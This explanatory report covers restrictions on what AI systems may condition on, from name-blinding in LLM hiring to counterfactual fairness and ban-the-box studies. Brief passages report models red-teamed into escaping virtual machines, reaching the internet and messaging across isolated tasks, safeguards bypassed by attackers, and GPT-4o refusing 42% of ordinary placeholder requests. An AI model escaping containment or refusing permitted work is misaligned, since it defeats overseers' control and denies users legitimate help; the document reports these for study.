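# Restricting what an AI system may condition on: what it protects and what it costs

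## What it means to restrict an AI system's inputs

An input restriction is a deliberate limit on the information that an AI system's outputs may depend on. An employer imposes one by removing names from job applications before a model scores them. A developer imposes one by cutting a model off from the internet, or by removing texts on dangerous biology from its training data. These measures aim to prevent a system from acting on information by withholding it, which fails when the system can infer, look up or relearn that information from what is left. Even when a restriction works, it may remove useful abilities along with unwanted ones.

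*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple example of restricting inputs. The researchers had five large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply) act as a Japanese recruiter and score 60 résumés from 1 to 10. They submitted each résumé under twelve male and twelve female first names, changing only the name, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from it. Résumés with female names scored about 0.16 points higher. Instructing the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender narrowed the gap by about 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Using a filter to replace the name with a neutral placeholder removed 0.135 points of the gap, which this part of the analysis put at 0.139.

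GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, which clashed with its content safety filter, so the researchers had to leave it out of this comparison. The near-perfect result for the other four models owes much to the study's design, because removing the name made the male and female versions of a résumé identical, and any remaining difference was noise. A real Japanese résumé of this type includes a photograph of the candidate, which could still reveal gender after the name is removed.

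An AI system conditions on a piece of information when its output depends on that information. The system may receive the information at run time or have learned it earlier in training. The gap in the hiring scores required both a name in the prompt and a learned association between names such as Honoka and women, so removing either would have closed it. The filter removed the name but not the association, so the gap would presumably return whenever the filter missed a name.

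### Where a restriction can act

The narrowest restrictions limit which variables a particular decision can use. The recruiter's filter removes the name, and a lender might remove the applicant's sex from the form its scoring model reads. Sex and race are the usual examples of a protected attribute, a trait that a decision should not depend on.

Other restrictions close channels at run time. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a mailbox, can fetch information that nobody put in its instructions, so a limit has to cover what the agent can reach as well as what it has received. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's most advanced models now work with a stored version of the web while they train. This limit applies during training, but it still restricts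 run-time channels because it governs what a model can reach while it works on its practice tasks. Boxing takes the same approach much further, confining an AI system by limiting the channels between it and the world.

A restriction can also act on the data a model learns from. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model acquires broad knowledge by learning to predict a very large body of text. This stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Data filtering removes chosen documents or words before the model learns from them. Developers can filter for reasons other than danger. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model pretrained on text from institutional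 archives with a cutoff date of 1913, so that its predictions would not draw on anything that happened later.

These choices differ in how much they affect and how easily a developer can reverse them. Deleting a variable affects one decision, and an employer can quickly restore it. A gap in the training data affects every use of the model, good or bad. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers may discover filtering mistakes only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from scratch.

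### Safeguards that leave the information in place

Many familiar safeguards don't withhold any information from the model. A content filter on a model's outputs blocks an answer after the model has produced it. Refusal training, a kind of post-training, teaches a model to decline certain requests that it has the knowledge to fulfil. The instruction to ignore candidates' names resembled refusal training but took less effort, since the model still received the names and was only told to disregard them.

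*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between keeping harmful knowledge out of a model and training a model to resist misuse of knowledge it has. It reports that, for models released up to mid-2025, attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time. But no prompt can extract knowledge that a model never acquired and cannot work out, although an attacker may be able to supply that knowledge.

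Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge it has acquired. It is harder to classify because it is meant to remove that knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, which suggests that most or all of the knowledge was still in the model.

Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use) make similar distinctions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has separate terms for a system that cannot issue commands to machinery, a system that cannot access certain networks or data, and a system that is "knowledge-limited". Only the last two concern inputs. The claim that a system is knowledge-limited is by far the hardest to support, because it covers what the system could deduce as well as what it could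 retrieve.

### Causal graphs and proxies

How much a system can deduce about a withheld variable depends on how that variable relates to the ones that remain. Researchers draw these relations as a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and never lead back to where they started. A variable's descendants are all the variables it affects, directly or through a chain of arrows.

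Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, illustrate this with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its objective. The right number depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure. It does have a step count from a fitness tracker. Activity affects the step count, so the step count is a descendant of activity, and the system can use it to estimate activity. A permitted variable that serves in this way for a withheld one is a proxy. (Nobody is hiding the activity in this example, but the inference would be the same if somebody were.)

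Now suppose the tracker also estimates walking distance from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information for a system that already has the step count. But if a designer hid the step count, the distance estimate would become the best remaining clue to physical activity, so hiding the count would achieve little.

Proxies are often effects of the variable they reveal, so the easiest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have the same distribution had that attribute been different. Proxies can also be causes of the protected attribute. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues point out that a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, and recommend treating the mother's race as protected too.

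A proxy may have legitimate uses, in which case removing it also removes useful information. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) signalled race on anonymised résumés by adding either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or one that is not (Georgetown or Emory). Employers also have ordinary reasons to want to know where a candidate studied.

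### Measuring protection and cost

A restriction's protection is how much it reduces the unwanted dependence or capability, and its cost is how much it reduces useful performance. For the four models that Hoffstedde's team could analyse, the protection was nearly complete. The cost is less clear. Scores did not shift in general when the name was removed, which is reassuring, but the experiment did not measure whether the scores identified good employees. For GPT-4o the cost was clear, at 42% of requests.

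For an ideal decision maker, decision theory gives the cost an exact form. The value of information of a variable X is:

value of information = (best expected payoff when the decision can depend on X) − (best expected payoff when it cannot)

The value of an input X is the best payoff a decision maker can achieve with X minus the best it can achieve without X, when everything else it can observe stays the same. This difference is never negative, because a decision maker that has X can always ignore it. So withholding X cannot raise the best achievable payoff on the objective a system already has. The argument for a restriction has to rest on something that objective leaves out, such as fairness, or on the expectation that a real system, unlike an ideal one, will use X badly.

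In a simple game, a system guesses whether the world is in state A, which has a probability of 60%, or state B, which has a probability of 40%. A right guess scores 1 and a wrong guess scores 0. A system that observes the state is always right, so its expected score is 1.0. A system that observes nothing does best to guess A every time, for an expected score of 0.6. A third system observes only a proxy, a signal that indicates the true state 80% of the time in either state. Its best policy is to follow the signal, for an expected score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8.

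Suppose the designer wants the guess not to depend on the state. One way to measure the dependence is the probability that the guess is A when A is true, minus the probability that the guess is A when B is true. If the system has the state as an input, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1. If it has only the proxy, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it has neither, it always outputs A, so the difference is zero.

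| What the system observes | Expected payoff | Cost of the restriction | Dependence on the state | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 1.0 | none | 1.0 | none |
| Only the proxy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

Leaving the proxy in place when hiding the state halves the loss in task performance but removes 60% of the protection. A small loss is therefore ambiguous. The withheld variable may have been of little use for the task, or the system may still be inferring it from a proxy.

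Weaker proxies may have no effect. If the signal were right only 55% of the time, following it would give an expected payoff of 0.55, and the system would do better to ignore it and keep saying A. The signal would still carry some information about the state, but that information could help the system only if the odds or payoffs were different.

The game is harsher than most real cases because the payoff depends only on the hidden state, so useful dependence and unwanted dependence are the same. In hiring they overlap far less, because a first name has little bearing on whether someone can do the job.

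### Why processing cannot restore what is missing, and when it seems to

There is a theorem behind the hope that restrictions work. Call the withheld variable X, everything the system has to go on Y, and the system's output Z. Write I(X; Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. If X bears on Z only by way of Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the data processing inequality. However sophisticated the processing, the output cannot contain more information about X than Y did, so if Y contained none, the output contains none either. This is why the walking-distance estimate could add no information to the step count, and why no model could systematically favour one of two identical résumés.

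The condition that X bears on Z only through Y is hard to meet. Y has to include every route by which information about X could arrive, including combinations of clues that are weak individually. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer candidates' gender from the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies on résumés without names. They scored the answers with F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. Given the languages alone, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47, the same as with none of these details. Activities brought the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details (building custom PCs for men, baking pastries for women), so an ordinary résumé would probably reveal less.

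Information can reach a model through its training data in ways that are easy to overlook. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions an earlier model that was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 but still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which came from the scanned pages. A model may also infer a fact that no single document states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a "surprising ability" of language models to infer general knowledge from its constituents in the training data, and leaves open whether dangerous capabilities could arise this way from documents that a filter had approved.

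Run-time channels have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own offline training environment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that should seal a program off from the real one), new paths to the internet, and ways to pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks.

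Another difficulty is that mutual information does not account for how hard the information is to extract. By this measure, a coded message containing an enemy's whole plan is highly informative even to a reader who cannot break the code. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes counting only the information that an observer with limited computing power can use, and by that measure decryption does create information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, likewise show that the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power.

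This is consistent with the inequality, which limits what any observer could extract, however powerful. But when a developer finds that a model cannot infer X from the remaining inputs, that doesn't prove the information is absent. The model may be too weak to extract it, in which case a stronger model with the same inputs could succeed.

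## Deleting a variable and the proxies that remain

The simplest way to stop a model from using a protected attribute is to leave the attribute out of its inputs and change nothing else. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. As Kusner and colleagues define it, an algorithm meets the standard as long as it does not explicitly use the attribute, no matter how closely its other inputs track race or sex.

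An engineer can follow this rule by deleting a column, without any theory of how race affects schooling or income. A lawmaker can write it in one sentence, and an inspector can check an employer's compliance by reading the application form. The rule also guarantees one kind of equal treatment, since two people whose files match on every permitted variable get the same prediction.

American "ban the box" laws take the same approach to criminal records by removing the question about convictions, often a checkbox, from job applications. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, cite a 2021 count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of the policy.

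### How weak proxies combine

Suppose half of all applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and a permitted variable indicates the right group for 80% of the members of each. The variable then indicates A for 80% of A's members and 20% of B's. Because the groups are the same size, the odds are 4 to 1 that an applicant for whom it indicates A belongs to A, a probability of 80%.

Now add a second clue that is equally reliable and independent of the first within each group. If it also points to A, it multiplies the odds by four again:

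odds of A = 1 × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 16 to 1

This is a probability of about 94%. The two clues agree in 68% of cases. When they disagree, they cancel out and leave the odds even. A third clue breaks the tie, and the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The starting odds matter too. If only one applicant in ten belonged to A, two clues pointing to A would give odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%.

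Real clues overlap, so they add less than this calculation suggests. But real files contain many more clues, such as the hobbies that revealed candidates' gender in the study by Tan's team.

Training gives weight to whatever helps predict past outcomes. If group membership helped and is no longer available, the variables correlated with it become more useful, and the model will tend to give them more weight than before. This can happen even if the model never explicitly infers anyone's group.

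### The red car

Deleting an attribute can make a fair model unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer can observe the car's colour but not the driver's temperament.

A simple numerical example illustrates the problem. Let U be 1 for an aggressive driver and 0 for a careful one, and let accident risk equal U. Let A be 1 for members of the group that likes red cars and 0 for everyone else. The car's redness, X, is A + U, and the four combinations of A and U are equally common.

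| Driver | Redness | True risk | Predicted from redness | Predicted from redness and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, A = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Aggressive, A = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Aggressive, A = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an insurer leaves race out, its best prediction is X / 2. On average, it then assigns a risk of 0.75 to the group that likes red cars and 0.25 to the other, although both have a true average of 0.5. An insurer that uses race can predict X − A, which removes the part of the redness that race explains and leaves only the driver's temperament. Ordinary regression on both variables produces this correction without anyone having to design it.

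The result depends on the causal graph, in which race affects the choice of car but not accidents. If race also affected the outcome, for instance through discrimination, a regression that included race would reproduce that effect, and correcting for it would require an explicit causal model.

### Race in medical images

The insurer could at least identify redness as the proxy and drop it. In medical imaging, researchers have found a strong proxy for race that they cannot locate. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Their three main collections held chest x-rays from about 209,000 patients. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and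 1 is perfect.

The models scored above 0.91 for Asian, Black and white patients alike on x-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. They scored 0.87 and 0.90 on chest CT scans from other hospitals, and 0.81 on mammograms.

The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing the bone-density information made little difference. But a model trained on data with equal disease distribution scored only 0.75, so the mix of diseases may explain part of the effect.

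Degrading the images did not help much. The models still recognised race in x-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were x-rays, and in most cases they did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that it may be impossible to make such models "colorblind" by removing the features that encode race.

The researchers trained these models to predict race, but an ordinary diagnostic model has no such training. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same work, therefore included a test closer to normal use. The team trained a network to detect disease, froze everything it had learned, and replaced only its final layer with one that predicted race. The AUC was 0.86, which showed that the network had picked up features that reveal race while learning to diagnose.

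The 2022 paper relied on a general belief that radiologists cannot see race in an x-ray. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested this belief in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025). Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, guessed patients' race from 480 chest x-rays and did barely better than chance. A model trained without demographic labels contained enough information to identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. A doctor checking such a model's work would therefore be unlikely to notice that it was treating patients differently by race.

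Sometimes the source of a proxy is easier to find. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used four vital signs to distinguish Black from white intensive-care patients, with an AUC of 0.74. Much of the information came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Its readings vary with skin colour. Combined with heart and breathing rates, they gave an AUC of 0.72. The AUC fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen measurements taken from an artery.

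Not every medical image reveals race this well. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart but were much worse at predicting race, and that their race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

A model may also contain information about race without using it much. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could predict patients' race from what six image models encoded, with an average AUC of 0.83. They then removed the part of that signal that a linear formula could detect and retrained the diagnostic step. Diagnostic AUC fell by an average of only 0.0015, compared with 0.018 when they did the same for heart failure. The gap in diagnostic AUC between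 racial groups averaged 0.069, far too large for this use of race to explain.

The removal was incomplete, since a more flexible model could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. But when the team used a nonlinear removal method on five attributes, race and sex again mattered least. This weakens the case for removing race from these models to close the gap, which in this study varied with how common each finding was in each group. However, *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) describes a way of altering chest x-rays and brain scans that made race harder to detect and improved fairness between groups.

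### Hiding criminal records from employers

Ban-the-box laws test the same idea on human decision makers. The laws withhold applicants' criminal records from employers, but race remains as a proxy. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, who are more likely to have a record. The worry was that employers who could no longer ask about a record would use race to guess whether an applicant had one.

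For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Companies that had never asked about convictions served as a comparison group to account for other changes over the same period.

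The laws only delayed employers' access to criminal records. According to an earlier version of the study, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), New Jersey employers could check records after a first interview, and New York City employers could check them after a conditional job offer. An employer who expected to reject people with records still had a reason to guess who had one before interviewing them, because interviews take time.

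Slides published by the Minneapolis Fed (2018) give the share of applicants whom employers called back, at companies that had asked about convictions before the law:

| Applicant's name | Before, with a conviction | Before, no conviction | After, record hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctively Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Distinctively white | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

Applicants with convictions did better once employers could not see their records, so the restriction achieved its immediate purpose. But white applicants with convictions gained far more than Black applicants with convictions, and Black applicants without convictions did worse. White applicants' advantage over Black applicants in callbacks grew from 7% to 43%.

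The table also allows a rough estimate of what employers assumed. If they treated a Black applicant with a hidden record as a mixture of the two earlier types, a callback rate of 10.3% implies that they assumed about a 57% chance he had a conviction. The same reasoning implies that they assumed no white applicants had one. The 2016 version cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. Rates among young men seeking entry-level jobs may differ, but the comparison fits Agan and Starr's conclusion that employers overestimated the real difference.

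The experiment used fictitious applicants, so it could not measure employment. *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) compared places that adopted the policy at different times, using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey. It found that the policy reduced employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points.

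Later work has cast doubt on that figure. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), Burton and Wasser corrected errors in how the laws had been coded. They still found the effect in the same survey, but detected none in a second, much larger government survey. Kaestner and Wang extended the analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers, and found no consistent effect on employment for Black, white or Hispanic men. They traced the earlier decline mainly to laws that covered only state government jobs, and judged it implausible that such laws had so large an effect.

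Researchers also disagree about whether the policy helps people with records get work. Craigie found in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (2020) that it raised their chance of holding a public-sector job by about 30%. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues found in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (2025) that there was little or no improvement at a Texas medical centre that adopted the policy voluntarily in 2014. They suggest managers may have relied more on other traits correlated with a criminal record, though the study had no data on race.

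The evidence is strongest for the first stage of hiring, where Agan and Starr assigned names and records at random. It is much weaker for employment as a whole, where the effect may be small or absent. One reason could be that some employers did not comply. Kaestner and Wang cite a finding that 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still had the banned question on their forms in 2016.

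### Whether to give the model the attribute

If withholding information leads to worse guesses about a disadvantaged group, supplying more of it might help. Doleac and Hansen describe work by Wozniak (2015), who found that Black employment rose by 7 to 30% when employers required drug tests. The tests let Black applicants who did not use drugs prove it to employers who might otherwise have assumed that they did. Supplying more information helps only when employers' assumptions are more negative than the truth.

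In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) extend the argument to race itself. They propose that an institution first use race to make the most accurate predictions it can, then address fairness when deciding how to use them, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. In their example of college admissions, including race could improve both the expected performance of admitted students and the representation of Black students.

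Suppose that Black applicants with a given test score go on to earn better grades than white applicants with the same score, because their schools prepared them less well for the test. A model that doesn't use race has to average the two groups' relationships between scores and grades, so it underrates the Black applicants. Similarly, the insurer overcharged careful drivers with red cars because it could not take their race into account.

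The argument is weaker when the outcome data are biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records, when police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol most. The most accurate prediction of arrests would then reproduce the pattern of policing, and adding race could make it do so more closely. A fairer threshold could offset some of the distortion, but only if the city knew how large it was.

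One can also object on principle that using race is itself unequal treatment. In the insurance example, two of the drivers have equally red cars, but the race-aware insurer charges one of them more because of race. The insurer can reply that they drive differently, but it inferred that difference from race and a causal graph that might be wrong, without observing how either of them drives.

US employment law largely supports the objection. As Agan and Starr explain, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people differently by race or sex based on a generalisation about the group, even an accurate one. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a pension plan, ruling that an employer could not rely on the well-supported prediction that women live longer than men.

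An institution can also record the attribute without giving it to the model. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections include patients' self-reported race where possible, so that researchers can compare a model's performance across groups. A hospital that deletes race from its records can no longer make that comparison, even though the model can still infer race from the x-rays.

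## Counterfactual fairness and what it costs in accuracy

The insurer in the red car example needed to know each driver's race to keep race from affecting the price. Counterfactual fairness makes this approach a general rule. It restricts what a prediction may depend on, but not what data the system may receive.

Kusner and colleagues state the rule using a causal model with three parts. The observed variables are the protected attribute A and a person's other recorded attributes, X. The background variables U, such as a driver's temperament, are unobserved, and no observed variable affects them. The structural equations express each observed variable as a function of its causes.

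A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every possible prediction y, and every other value a′ that the attribute could take,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

The notation A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and letting all the consequences follow, while the background variables stay as they were. The left side describes the prediction a person actually gets, and the right side describes the one the same person would get if the attribute were different.

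### Computing a counterfactual

Take a careful driver from the group that likes red cars, with A = 1 and redness X = 1. The structural equation is X = A + U. Finding out what would have happened with A = 0 takes three steps:

1. Abduction infers the background variables from the evidence. Here U = X − A = 0.
2. Action sets the attribute to its new value, A = 0.
3. Prediction recomputes everything the attribute affects, using the same U. The new redness is X = 0 + 0 = 0.

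An insurer that predicts risk as X / 2 would give this driver 0.5 in the real world and 0 in the counterfactual one, so its predictor is unfair. The predictor X − A gives 0 in both. Here the evidence determines U exactly, but more often it only narrows U to a range of likely values, so the definition compares probabilities.

Counterfactual fairness protects individuals. A weaker rule might require only that the average prediction stay the same if everyone's protected attribute changed. Kusner and colleagues point out that a predictor could satisfy that weaker rule while discriminating strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half.

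### Why variables the attribute does not affect are safe

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect.

W denotes these inputs and g(W) denotes the predictor. Abduction uses the person's real data, so both sides of the definition start from the same distribution for U. Action then changes A. When the prediction step recomputes the other variables, the change spreads only along arrows that lead out of A, and no chain of these arrows reaches W. For any given U, W and therefore g(W) are the same whether the attribute is a or a′, so the two sides of the definition are equal. A predictor can also use background variables, because they are never descendants of A.

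The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the predictor X − A is fair even though it uses the car's colour, a descendant of race. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) extends this idea to other descendants. Its method computes what a person's features would have been in each group, averages the real and counterfactual versions, and gives the predictor that average along with U. The average is the same whichever group the person belongs to, so any predictor trained on it is fair if the causal model is right.

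### Three levels of method

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor, which rely on increasingly strong assumptions.

Level 1 uses only observed variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. A developer needs to know which variables the attribute affects, but not how. But race and sex may affect nearly everything in a person's file, which would leave little to predict from.

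Level 2 assumes that an unobserved background variable, such as a student's knowledge, helps cause the observed variables. The developer estimates this variable from test scores and the protected attribute, then trains the predictor on the estimate. The estimate includes the attribute because the same test score may indicate greater knowledge in a student whose race lowered the score.

Level 3 assumes each observed variable is the sum of a part explained by the attribute and an independent remainder, called a residual. Suppose grades average 3.2 in one group and 3.0 in another. A student with a 3.3 has a residual of 0.1 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The predictor uses the residual instead of the grade. This keeps more of the information in the grades, but it assumes group membership shifts everyone's grade by the same amount.

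Levels 2 and 3 require data on the protected attribute, even though the final prediction should not depend on it. A company that has deleted race from its records cannot use either level.

These methods also give different predictions to people with identical scores. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, defends this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* with the example of a disability that makes studying harder. Suppose the disability lowers anyone's score by 10 points, and two applicants, one of whom has it, both score 150. The applicant with the disability would have scored 160 without it, and the other would have scored 140 with it. A predictor that averages each applicant's two possible scores gives the first 155 and the second 145, so the first gets credit for doing well in harder circumstances.

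When the attribute is race, such an adjustment may conflict with Title VII, the employment law described earlier. The definition itself is more compatible with American law. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) note that courts often ask a similar question, such as whether an employer would have made the same decision if the person's sex had been different.

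### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their methods on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their earlier grade-point average, LSAT entrance exam score, race and sex. The researchers believed that race and sex affected both the earlier grades and the exam scores, so no observed variable qualified for Level 1.

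For Level 2, they assumed that a student's knowledge, race and sex affect all three academic measures. They estimated each student's knowledge from this model and used only that estimate to predict first-year grades. For Level 3, they predicted earlier grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then used the residuals to predict first-year grades. They trained every predictor on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of an error, with extra weight on large errors.

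| Predictor | What it uses | Test error | Increase over the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | none |
| Unaware | Grades, LSAT | 0.894 | 2.4% |
| Fair, Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 6.4% |
| Fair, Level 3 | Residuals of grades and LSAT | 0.918 | 5.2% |

The fair predictors were less accurate than a model that only left out race and sex. But the researchers believed that first-year grades were biased by race and sex. If they were right, some of the added error arises because the fair predictors don't reproduce that bias.

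The evidence that counterfactual fairness protects people is weaker than the evidence that it reduces accuracy. To test the full and unaware models, the researchers generated artificial students from their own Level 2 model and changed the students' race or sex. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, though the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the fitted causal model contained only a weak link between sex and academic scores. These results show how the predictors behave if the causal model is correct, but they cannot be used to check whether the model is correct.

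A later test suggests that the Level 3 model rests on a false assumption, that the residuals are independent of race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, repeated the experiment and compared four groups defined by race and sex. Both the residuals and the Level 3 predictions differed between groups by far more than chance could explain, while the Level 2 predictions showed no detectable difference. The Level 3 predictor was again more accurate, with an error of 0.908 against 0.936 for Level 2, but some of that advantage may have come from information about race and sex that the residuals still carried.

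### The smallest possible loss

The law school results show how much accuracy particular methods lose. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) derived the smallest loss of accuracy possible for any perfectly fair method. Their analysis covers two groups. Its two main assumptions are that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute, and that a person's protected attribute and other features are enough to work out the background variables exactly.

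Under these assumptions, an unrestricted predictor in effect knows both U and A. A fair predictor has to give the same answer for both values of A, so it can use only U. Its best answer is a weighted average:

fair prediction = (share of the person's own group) × (best prediction for the person as they are) + (share of the other group) × (best prediction for their counterfactual self)

Let p be the share of people in one group, and let Δ be the difference between the two groups' expected outcomes for people with the same U. The weighted average misses the first group's expected outcome by (1 − p)Δ and the second group's by pΔ. The average squared miss is

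p(1 − p)²Δ² + (1 − p)p²Δ² = p(1 − p)Δ²

Averaging this over all values of U gives the excess risk, the smallest increase in squared error possible under perfect fairness. For predictors that output probabilities and are scored by cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, the excess risk is I(A; Y | U), the information the attribute A provides about the outcome Y once the background variables U are known.

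Both results give the value of information, introduced at the start of the report, for the protected attribute when U is already known. In the red car example, race has no effect on accidents, so Δ is zero and fairness does not reduce accuracy. Accuracy falls when the attribute affects the outcome itself.

Suppose discrimination lowers students' grades by 0.4 points in a group that makes up half the population. The excess risk is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. If the group makes up only a tenth of the population, the excess risk falls to 0.09 × 0.16 = 0.0144. Although this average is small, the fair predictor overestimates the minority's grades by 0.36 points, while underestimating everyone else's by only 0.04.

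An overestimate can help or harm the person who receives it, depending on what happens next. Silva discusses a business owner who gets a loan because of a fair prediction but has prejudiced customers. The business may still fail and leave the owner in debt. Silva argues that institutions should share that risk, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks, instead of refusing the loan.

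The formula also assumes that the counterfactuals are correct. Zhou and colleagues show that if a predictor's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its inputs, and the estimated counterfactual features are off by at most ε, then changing the attribute can shift predictions by at most Lε on average. In their simulations, adding noise to the counterfactuals reduced accuracy and, especially, fairness. Their test based on the law school data used artificial students because nobody can observe a real student's counterfactual grades.

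Recent papers report small losses on some measures. *FairPFN* (2025) describes a pretrained model for tabular data that reduced the average effect of the protected attribute to below 0.01 on two real datasets, with accuracy comparable to an unfair model's. An average can be small because larger effects in opposite directions cancel out, although the researchers also examined individual predictions. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) leaves the original predictor and its accuracy unchanged, and applies the fairness requirement to a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Meeting the requirement can make these sets larger and therefore less informative.

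### College admissions and the lottery result

Excess risk measures prediction error. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) instead examines the results of decisions and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

One simulation had 100,000 applicants to a college with a limited number of places. Race affected applicants' educational opportunities, which in turn affected their preparation and test scores. The college could see only race and test scores. It wanted more of its students to graduate and more of them to come from a disadvantaged group.

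The researchers calculated the best admissions policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, a policy without the fairness constraint could have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission regardless of test score.

Counterfactual fairness can force a college to admit by lottery, with the same chance for every applicant. Suppose the highest chance of admission that any applicant has is 90%. Counterfactual fairness requires that applicant to have the same chance, on average, across all the scores they might have earned as a member of the other group. No score gives a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if each of those scores gives exactly 90%. If every score in the other group is possible, everyone in that group must have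 a 90% chance. By the same reasoning in reverse, everyone in the first group must have a 90% chance too. To stay within its limit on places, the college has to lower this shared chance for everyone.

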